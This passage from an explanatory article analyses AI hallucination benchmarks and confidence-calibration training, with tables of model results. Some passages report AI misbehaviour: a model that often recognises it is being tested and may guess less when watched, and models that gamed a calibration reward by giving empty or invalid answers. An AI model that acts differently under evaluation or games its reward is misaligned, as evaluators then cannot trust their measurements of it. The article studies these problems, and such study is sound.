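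With 3,000 questions, the sampling error is about ±3 points for Fable's net score and ±2 for Carbon's. So Carbon's lead is probably real, but the two Claude models are too close to rank.

Argon's rate fell from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis gives no reason. Both versions used the same grading model. Removing easy questions shouldn't matter much, because a strong model gets few of those wrong. Corrections to the answer key could matter more. When the key is wrong, the grader marks a right answer as a hallucination, and these cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors for a model that makes few real ones.

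Suppose Argon got half of the version 1 questions right, so a 15% hallucination rate means it answered 7.5% of all questions wrongly. Suppose also that the key was wrong for 3% of the questions, the estimated error rate for SimpleQA, and that Argon answered all of those correctly. Its true rate was then (7.5 − 3)/(50 − 3), or 9.6%. So a faulty key could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from the choice of new questions, in which case even new questions in the same format can change a hallucination rate severalfold.

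### Two ways to score 46

Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, which gives its net score of 46. A model with Argon's hallucination rate of 4% would get the same score with 48% of its answers right, because it would get only 2% of the questions wrong. Argon's share of correct answers can't be much more than 48%, since it is not among the top three. The table compares the two profiles over 100 questions, with different penalties for a wrong answer.

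| | Fable 5.1 | A model with Argon's rate and 48% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 48 |
| Wrong | 22 | 2 |
| Abstained or partly right | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 4% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 48 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.5 | 57 | 47 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (net score) | 46 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 42 |

Someone who can easily check an answer, such as a programmer who asks for the name of a setting and tries it at once, loses little when it is wrong. Fable would give that person 20 more right answers. For someone who will copy a dosage or a legal deadline without checking it, a model with an error rate of about one in four is much worse than one that often gives no answer.

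A search tool makes abstention even more useful, because the model can look up missing facts. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and low hallucination rates may suit systems with search. Their example was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the rest.

The tie at 46 depends on the choice of penalty. Jackson and colleagues considered deducting half a point for a wrong answer instead of one, partly because a model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth at launch. With that change, Fable would lead by 10 points.

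Different models can also lead on the two measures. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate and gives fewer wrong answers overall than Carbon, but Carbon has the higher net score because it answers more questions correctly. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

### Differences between subjects

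No model led in every domain when AA-Omniscience launched. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and xAI's Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The rankings of less capable models also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast, for example, was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

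These differences appeared even though the format, instructions and scoring stayed the same, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to its reliability in a particular profession. But the domain rankings don't show where a model is overconfident, because the net score combines knowledge with caution. Grok 4 could have led in health by answering more medical questions correctly or by guessing less often. A hallucination rate for each domain would help distinguish between these explanations.

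The current results have a similar limit, because Artificial Analysis colours each domain's scores separately, from the best model in that domain to the worst. The colours show which models do well in law, but not whether models in general do worse in law than in health.

Scores for single topics are also much less certain than the overall score. Version 1.1 averages about 71 questions per topic, so a model like Fable would have a sampling error of around ±19 points on a typical topic. The 600 questions published with version 1 included only about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using them to compare domains or topics.

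### The same models on SimpleQA

Three of the models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment also appear in the early AA-Omniscience results. The SimpleQA figures below come from runs where the prompt contained only the question, and the hallucination rate is calculated the same way as on AA-Omniscience. The model versions and settings may differ slightly between the two tests.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong, as a share of the rest | AA-Omniscience: right | AA-Omniscience: wrong, as a share of the rest |
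|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 97% | 53% | 80–90% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 92% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 86% | 39% | 81% |

The models rank in the same order by accuracy on both tests, with Gemini 3 Pro well ahead and the other two level. All three gave wrong answers to most of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, even on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions encouraged them to abstain. So they were overconfident on both tests.

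However, Grok 4 and GPT-5 switch places on hallucination rate. Grok 4 guessed slightly more than GPT-5 on SimpleQA but much less on AA-Omniscience. The tests' instructions may explain this better than their subject matter. On SimpleQA, Grok 4's net score was just below GPT-5's until the prompt stated the penalty, and then it was just above. The gaps are small, but they suggest that Grok 4 becomes more cautious when the prompt gives it a reason to. This kind of rank change does bear on overconfidence, because users rarely include such a reason in their prompts.

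### Tests that set a different task

Other rank changes are weak evidence of overconfidence. A test can reveal overconfidence only if the model has a real chance to abstain and gives a wrong answer instead. Jackson and colleagues point out that in programming, an attempt that fails may still be worth making. A low programming score may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than overconfidence.

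The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 22% on AA-Omniscience, a record low at the time. But it scored only 48 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average over many kinds of task, while the leaders scored 57. When AA-Omniscience launched, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, also did well on it despite ranking below the leading models on many other evaluations. Both models were less capable than the leaders but more likely to say they did not know an answer.

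The same applies to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Tom's Hardware describes as first on the Index overall but behind Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro on knowledge work. In the knowledge-work tests, models prepare documents or carry out office tasks, often from files they are given. A model can do badly by missing an instruction or analysing a spreadsheet poorly, without claiming to know something it doesn't.

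Tests with source documents can measure a different kind of hallucination. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, gives no credit for a task if the result contains a material hallucination when compared with the documents. Because the relevant facts are in those documents, a mistake may come from misreading them. A model that declines to do the legal work fails, whereas on AA-Omniscience it should decline to answer when it lacks a fact. A model could therefore rank high on one test and low on the other even if it judges its own knowledge equally well on both.

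Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a former AA-Omniscience leader, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's on Artificial Analysis's measure, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In the outlet's own fact-checking test, however, it verified only about a quarter of the statements, which was significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and worse even than Gemini 3 Pro. The test was informal, and the outlet describes the results as initial. A model might also verify too few statements because it is overcautious, which is different from asserting false ones. Still, the result shows that a model can improve greatly on AA-Omniscience without becoming more useful for checking facts.

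According to Tom's Hardware, Google claims that in its own tests Carbon cuts unsupported claims by twice as much as Argon does. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate is nearly three times Argon's. AA-Omniscience tests only answers from memory, so both results can be true if Carbon guesses more often than Argon when it must rely on memory but keeps closer to the evidence when it has some.

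### Have developers tuned models to the test?

Developers have a particular reason to do well on this benchmark because it has counted towards the Intelligence Index since January 2026. In the current version, accuracy makes up 10% of the Index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, makes up another 5%. Fable gets 6.8 + 1.6 = 8.4 points. The cautious model with the same net score would get 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6. That 1.2-point difference is larger than Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the whole Index, which was 59 to 58 at Carbon's launch.

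The formula can even lower a model's Index score when it answers more questions correctly. If Fable turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a right answer, its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the Index. But its 22 wrong answers would then be out of 31 questions it didn't get right instead of 32, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.11 points.

The crudest way to raise a model's score is to train it on the published questions, but it would then do better on those than on the ones Artificial Analysis keeps private. Artificial Analysis compared the two sets for 86 models when it launched version 1.1. The net scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is the maximum, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

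This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it looks. The company had removed the old public questions, so if the new ones first appeared with version 1.1, no model tested at launch could have trained on them. For version 1, Jackson and colleagues had also chosen the public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set. If they did this again, the two scores should have agreed closely at launch. That agreement is mainly useful as a baseline for later models. For those models, the gap between each model's two scores will matter more than the correlation, because one model with a public score 10 points too high would hardly change a correlation over 86 models.

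The check also can't detect adaptation to the type of question. Jackson and colleagues describe how they generated the questions, and they published the prompts for answering and grading. A developer could use a similar method to write thousands of new questions, find which ones a model gets wrong, and train it to abstain on those. The model's scores on the public and private questions would then rise together.

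Such training would not be cheating, and users would benefit if the habit of abstaining carried over to other questions. Jackson and colleagues released the first public set partly to help developers build more reliable models. But the training would improve the model on the covered domain, and neither set of questions would measure its behavior outside that domain.

Google's recent progress fits either explanation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, relays Google's claim that Argon's hallucination rates are down by more than two thirds. That is close to the drop on version 1 of AA-Omniscience, from about half for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15% for Argon. The claim would support a general improvement only if Google used a substantially different test. Mowshowitz also complains that Google's safety report switches between older models when comparing them with Argon, so that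 Argon always wins.

He notes that the report also found that Argon recognises it is being tested much more often than earlier Gemini models did, which makes low rates harder to interpret. He considers the evidence mixed on how much this affects its behaviour. A short, difficult question with an instruction to abstain when unsure looks a lot like a test. If Argon guesses less when it recognises one, its 4% could understate how often it guesses in ordinary use, no matter how much the private questions differ from the public ones.

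## HalluHard and everyday tests: the same models in longer and repeated use

The GPT-5 models that OpenAI released in August 2025 do very well on two tests of factual accuracy. GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it replies, answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with web search, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's reference answers are wrong. On LongFact, which tests long answers, as few as about 1% of the models' claims are hallucinated, even without search. But on HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 64.8% without search. A later model, GPT-5.2-thinking, had a rate of 38.2% with search.

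HalluHard covers harder subjects than LongFact, uses conversations of several turns and checks claims more strictly, so overconfidence is only one possible reason for the gap between results on the two benchmarks.

### Three turns with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical questions from published guidelines. Half of the papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues chose papers and guidelines old enough that they could have been in the models' training data.

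Another language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, for three turns in total. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text of the answer.

An automatic judge then looks up the source of each claim it checks and decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper to claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it says the benchmark's answers should not change over time.

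Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks for invented packages, imports that fail, and functions or arguments that the real package lacks. If it finds one such error, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination.

To save money, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in each domain with citations and checked up to five claims per answer, which gives at most 1,500 claims per domain. They ran all 200 programming conversations.

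### Results by model and subject

The table gives hallucination rates in percent. The programming column counts whole answers and the others count claims, so the average mixes two units.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
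| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. It cut the rates in research and medicine by more than half but did not help in programming, where the small rise is within sampling error. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search halved the programming rate but made no clear difference in law.

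The HalluHard results don't follow the models' scores on short questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA's questions correctly when they came without a scoring rule, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37%, but the two are almost level on HalluHard without search. The mismatch is greater for Claude Haiku 4.5. It looked cautious on AA-Omniscience, where its hallucination rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, but on HalluHard without search its rate is well above that of GPT-5-thinking.

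HalluHard's rate, unlike AA-Omniscience's, leaves abstentions out of the denominator, which explains some of Haiku's fall. On the AA-Omniscience questions Haiku tried to answer, it was wrong about 58% of the time, much closer to its HalluHard rate. So the two results are compatible, but a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is a poor guide to how far to trust the claims a model does make.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

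For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. Either kind makes a claim a hallucination, so subtracting the source failures from the hallucination total leaves the claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them. The last two columns below come from this subtraction.

| Model, research questions | Source missing or miscited | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
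|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed about four fifths of the source failures for both models. It left the middle column almost unchanged for GPT-5.2-thinking, so nearly half of that model's claims still cited a real paper that did not support them. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss these errors.

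Press coverage has blurred this difference between the models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus's content errors fell much less than its source errors. Content errors did fall by a smaller proportion, 65% compared with 82% for source errors, but they fell by more percentage points, from 83.9% to 29.5%. The content figures also include nearly all the claims already counted as source errors.

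Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model could therefore find the right paper, read only its abstract or a summary, and guess the rest. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT did, while GPT retrieved more research papers. Part of Opus's advantage may come from citing pages it could read, which is a sensible way to avoid errors but differs from knowing when to express doubt.

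### Invented and obscure items

HalluHard's high hallucination rates could mean that models invent things freely, or only that obscure facts are hard to get right. To investigate, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions on art, geography, history, research and science. In art and research, they used the same question templates for nonexistent and real items. Half the items did not exist, such as a painting called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by a made-up artist. The others were real but little known, either works by minor artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. The questions asked for details such as a work's dimensions or a paper's DOI, the code that identifies it online.

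The models tended to abstain on the invented items and give wrong answers about the obscure ones, with little difference between subjects. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure names, unlike invented ones, often leave a consistent trace in the training data. The trace is enough to make the name look familiar but not to supply the answer, and the model guesses because a guess has some chance of being right.

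The last step is doubtful for some of the questions. A guessed DOI, unlike a guessed birthday, has almost no chance of being right, so guessing would gain almost nothing even under accuracy scoring. It seems more likely that the model is overconfident about the details because the title is familiar. In either case, the details resemble the rare facts in Kalai and colleagues' theory, which appear too rarely in training for a model to learn them.

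Some abstention benchmarks use invented names to make grading easy, since any answer other than "I don't know" or "that doesn't exist" is wrong. HalluLens, an earlier benchmark that includes such questions, also concluded that models can recognise things that don't exist. But a model can pass this kind of test by declining whenever a name is unfamiliar, and that rule doesn't help with a real paper whose title the model has seen only twice.

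Suppose training on invented names raises a model's abstention rate on them from 60% to 95%, while the model still answers 80% of questions about obscure real papers and gets most of those wrong. Its benchmark score would improve greatly, but users would see little improvement because they ask about real papers far more often than invented ones. A better test would include obscure items that exist and count right answers as well as abstentions, so that a model could not pass by declining everything unfamiliar.

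GPT-5.2-thinking abstained considerably more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models abstained less when they reasoned first. All the models abstained much more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers, so a model that tends to decline short questions may not abstain when it writes several paragraphs.

### Where the gap comes from

Subject matter has a large effect even when the format stays the same. Fan and colleagues' programming questions use the same design for four languages. Python, a very common language, had the lowest hallucination rate in nearly every configuration. GPT-5 without reasoning had a rate of 29% for Python, 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala. Rates also differ between long-answer benchmarks. OpenAI tested seven of its models without browsing, including four from the GPT-5 family. Their rates ranged from 0.8%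 to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts, and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, another benchmark that checks long answers claim by claim. LongFact's 1% is therefore a result for easy topics and weak evidence about long answers in general.

Length matters most in programming, because one invented function makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. If an answer used ten library functions and errors were independent, an error rate of just under 4% per function would produce GPT-5.2-thinking's 32% hallucination rate. In the other subjects, the rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, so a longer answer doesn't automatically raise it, but the reader still meets more errors. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 different sources at its lowest reasoning setting and 1,073 at its highest, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%.

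In law, research and medicine, the rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn on research questions reappeared later. The share ranged from about 4% (16 of 433 for DeepSeek's reasoning model) to 20% (34 of 166 for GPT-5.2). For most models, such repetition is too rare to explain much of the rise by itself. But a mistake can also lead to later errors without the model citing the same source again, and the count does not include those.

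The follow-up questions are another possible cause. The model playing the user is instructed to ask something specific about the earlier conversation, so later questions in law may be harder. Hallucination rates in programming fell over the three turns, which supports this explanation. Fan and colleagues observed that programming conversations often began with a request to build something and narrowed to repairing one function, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up. Asking the same follow-up questions in new conversations, without the earlier answers, would separate the two causes.

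HalluHard's stricter measure may explain much of the gap with LongFact. SAFE, the checker used in most work on LongFact, checks whether search results support a claim. HalluHard checks whether the source the model cited supports it. On legal questions, the judge must fail a source if the year, page or even paragraph is wrong, and must not correct obvious slips. A claim that is only partly supported counts as unsupported. A model can therefore state the law correctly but be marked as hallucinating because it gave the wrong page number. So the 84% for Opus on research questions doesn't mean that 84% of its statements about research were false.

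The instruction to cite also puts pressure on a model that has no search tool. For legal questions, it requires a citation at the end of every sentence that relies on an authority, and it doesn't mention that the model can decline to answer. The judge counts "I would need to verify this" as an abstention and doesn't penalise it, but the model isn't told this. HalluHard is closer to ordinary use than AA-Omniscience in that it doesn't encourage models to abstain, although few people demand a citation in every sentence.

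HalluHard changes all of these conditions together, so its results can't show how much each contributes. The clearest evidence of overconfidence is the share of claims with a missing or miscited source when the model could not search. Some of those errors are small mistakes in a page number or date. But a model that gives a precise reference to a nonexistent paper, without being able to look anything up, is presenting a guess as a fact when it could have used more tentative wording.

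### Improvement in newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and had lower hallucination rates in all four subjects, both with and without reasoning. The average fell from 71.8% to 58.8% without reasoning and from 64.8% to 53.8% with it. Both models came out before HalluHard, so OpenAI could not have tuned them to its questions. Some of the benefit of OpenAI's changes therefore carried over to a new test.

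Newer models may hallucinate less because they know more, rather than because they are more cautious. Larger models in the same family also do better, and size mostly adds knowledge. Average hallucination rates were 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. A rate measured over claims falls whether a model learns the right answer or leaves out the doubtful claim. GPT-5.2 abstained more on the short questions when it reasoned first, which gives some support for caution, but that result compares two settings of one model rather than an older model with a newer one.

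Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worse. With reasoning, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7 had average hallucination rates of 80.1% and 77.1%. The Decoder notes that such models usually keep up with the leaders on other benchmarks, and suspects that their developers optimised them for benchmark scores. HalluHard's results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, since a model could also do badly because it has learned fewer obscure facts. GPT-5-mini, a small model from a leading developer, had a rate almost as high as GLM-4.7's.

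All the models in the paper date from 2025, so the hallucination rates describe an older generation. The more useful findings for judging newer models are the differences between subjects and the gap between how often cited sources exist and how often they support the claims.

### Full Fact's daily questions

HalluHard simulates a conversation, but it doesn't test what happens when people ask a chatbot the same question on different days. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple and factual, and others concerned contested civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand against benchmark answers they had prepared.

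They used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current. Several also gave one set of rules for the whole United Kingdom, though the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

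Only some of this is overconfidence. Giving an old benefit rate as today's is a clear example, because the chatbot hasn't confirmed that the rate is current. Giving England's rule as Scotland's is similar, since a careful answer would ask where the person lives or list the differences. The transparency criterion measures the problem directly, because it covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. Inconsistency is weaker evidence of overconfidence. If a chatbot gives the right answer on five days out of seven and sounds certain every day, its implied confidence is close to 100% but its accuracy is 71%. If it says each time that it isn't sure, it is just as inconsistent but better calibrated.

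Ten weeks of daily questions produced about 1,500 answers from each chatbot, enough to study how answers change over time. But the answers cover only 22 questions, all chosen for their public importance, so the results can't give a general error rate. They are useful mainly because people checked answers to the kind of question the public asks, including questions whose correct answer needs a caveat that a short answer key would leave out.

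### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a larger test of repeated answers. Like Full Fact's test, it uses questions that ordinary people can understand, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose tasks that most people can also solve. Its 544 prompts, some with images, are grouped into families of four related prompts. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

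Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and they solved 100% of the families of related prompts when one success in several attempts was enough. When they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and related prompts, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

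Even small error rates can cause a drop this large, because they add up quickly over repeated answers. A model that is right 98% of the time, with errors that fall at random, has a 92% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 72% chance of getting sixteen. The stricter score is therefore useful to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check each result. The one-in-thirteen failure rate that Rojas gives for the best model applies to whole families, not to single easy questions. On single attempts, the leading models fail between one time in 50 and one in 25.

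Kelly and colleagues also selected the opening prompt of each family for difficulty. At least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a failure had to look absurd for such a capable system, so the error rates don't apply to easy questions in general. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. We should expect some improvement, because a prompt included because of one unlucky answer will tend to look easier when retried.

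The exam measures whether models are right every time. A model that miscounts the mugs in one attempt out of four should be only about 75% sure of its count, but the exam doesn't record whether it expresses any doubt. Most of the remaining errors have little to do with missing knowledge, since 73% of the wrong answers come from visual perception, where the model misreads the picture it was given. Extra reasoning helps much less with these errors than with text and symbols. Training a model to say "I don't know" about obscure facts would probably do little to prevent them either, because no unfamiliar name or missing fact alerts the model that it might be wrong.

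## Models trained to abstain, tested on questions they were not trained for

HalluHard and the everyday tests show that a model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. They don't show how much of this is due to training, because outsiders don't know which questions developers trained their commercial models on. Researchers can find out with small open-weight models by training a model to state its confidence, or to abstain, on one set of questions and then testing it on others. In most of these experiments, some of the improvement carries over to new subjects, but the model's confidence is usually much less accurate there than on questions like those it was trained on.

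### A reward for accurate confidence

Early work measured a model's confidence without training it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models label answers "true" or "false" and used the probability of the label as the measure of confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state their confidence accurately. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies to each question and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in future. The model gives an answer and then a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

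reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The z on its own is the usual reward for correctness. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q = p. The model therefore gets its highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, its expected score is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%.

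The p² also means that a model that reports its confidence honestly gets a higher reward for an answer that is more likely to be right, so the reward doesn't favor deliberately bad answers. Without the reward for correctness, such answers would be the best strategy, because an answer that is certain to be wrong and carries 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared term alone, it began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which left it with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

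A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can cause the same problem even with the reward for correctness. An answer given with 50% confidence that is right half the time earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model had to predict which of five options would come up next. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer nearly every time. The one trained with the squared penalty made real predictions, got 34% of them right and had a calibration error of 0.02.

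The derivation takes p as given, but a model has no access to p. It has only the cues in the question and in its own reasoning, and training teaches it a rule that turns those cues into a stated confidence. The reward is highest when, for each combination of cues, the stated confidence equals the share of right answers among the training questions with those cues. If answers with the same cues are right less often in another domain, the rule makes the model overconfident there. Training doesn't correct this, because it gives no reward on questions outside the training set.

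### When familiarity misleads

The familiarity of a name is one useful cue to whether a model's answer is right. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) found that small models were wrong two to three times as often about the least-known quarter of subjects as about the best-known quarter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rates were 89% and 32%.

Suppose a model trains on questions about people's nationalities and occupations, and the only cue it uses is whether the name is familiar. The confidence reward teaches it to state the percentages in the second column below. Someone then asks it for the dimensions of paintings. A familiar artist's name is a much weaker cue for these questions, because the training data may include a lot about a painter without the model learning the size of each canvas.

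| | Right on nationalities and occupations | Confidence after training | Right on dimensions of paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar name | 10% | 10% | 5% |

On the training questions, the model is perfectly calibrated. If 80% of the questions about paintings concern familiar artists, its average confidence on them is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%, but only 17% of its answers are right, so its calibration error is 0.41. If it uses the right threshold for the net score and answers whenever its confidence is above one half, it will answer every question about a familiar artist and lose an average of 0.6 points on each.

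Adding questions about paintings to the training set helps only if the model also learns to distinguish them from questions about nationalities. If half the questions about familiar names now concern paintings, a model that still uses only familiarity would learn to state 45% confidence for all of them. Its calibration error on the mixture would be zero, but it would be underconfident about nationalities and overconfident about paintings. A model that also uses the kind of detail requested could learn to state 70% for nationalities and 20% for paintings. Either model would be calibrated on a third kind of question, such as the prices of paintings, only if the cues it learned also predict its accuracy on those questions.

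*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a filter that blocked answers based on a single score. The score combined how much the model's repeated replies disagreed, whether rewording the question changed the reply, and how little the reply overlapped with the supplied text. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter let through answers to only three of 30 questions when the supplied text lacked the needed information. But it let through seven of ten when two sources contradicted each other, because the model picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, which made the answer look well supported. The sample is tiny and the model was not trained for this task, but a model that had learned to rely on its own consistency could make the same mistake.

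Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned six small models to say "I'm not sure" whenever the model had assigned its own answer a low probability, which required no answer key. They then tested the models on questions about people and things that didn't appear in training. Fine-tuning reduced the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were wrong from 45% to 16%. But the model then answered only 38% of the questions, so it got about 32% of all the questions right, compared with about 55% before fine-tuning if it had answered them all. The experiment shows that a model can learn to abstain on questions about names that didn't appear in training. All the questions were short and factual, so it doesn't show what happens with other kinds.

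### Calibration inside and outside the training domain

Damani and colleagues tested their reward more widely. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the HotpotQA questions and both from another third, so that the model could answer some questions only from memory, if at all. For comparison, they trained other copies with the usual reward for correctness alone.

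The table gives calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1. "Outside" is an average over six other benchmarks for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

| Training | Inside the training domain | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| None (tested on mathematics) | 0.39 | 0.45 |
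| Mathematics, reward for correctness | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, reward for correctness and confidence | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Rewarding correctness alone reduced the error inside the training domain but raised it elsewhere. Accuracy rose on the kinds of question used in training and hardly changed on others, while the model kept stating very high confidence on both. The confidence reward reduced the error both inside and outside the domain, so some of what the model learned transferred. The remaining error was still seven times as large outside the domain as inside it for HotpotQA, and two and a half times as large for mathematics.

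The averages hide large differences between benchmarks, so the next table shows the HotpotQA model's results on each of the six. The last column gives the calibration error the model would have if it gave the same answers but always stated 50% confidence.

| Test | Right answers | Calibration error | Error if confidence were always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
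| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The model did almost as well on TriviaQA as on HotpotQA but badly on SimpleQA, although TriviaQA and SimpleQA both consist of short factual questions. Its calibration error was largest on the easiest test, CommonsenseQA, where it was mainly underconfident, and on the hardest, SimpleQA, where it was mainly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, 91% of its answers were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.09 of the 0.30 error and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where 12% were right, at least 0.22 of the error must be overconfidence.

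The imaginary model that always states 50% has an average error of 0.23 over the six tests, hardly worse than the trained model's 0.21. The trained model is still more useful, because its confidence helps somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. If you picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one would have the higher confidence about 68% of the time. A constant confidence scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing.

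A single test outside the training domain is weak evidence that calibration transfers. The model rewarded only for correctness consistently stated 85% to 100% confidence. CommonsenseQA was easy enough for that to be about right, so the model's calibration error there was 0.09, far lower than that of the model trained to state its confidence. On SimpleQA, the correctness-only model's calibration error was 0.88.

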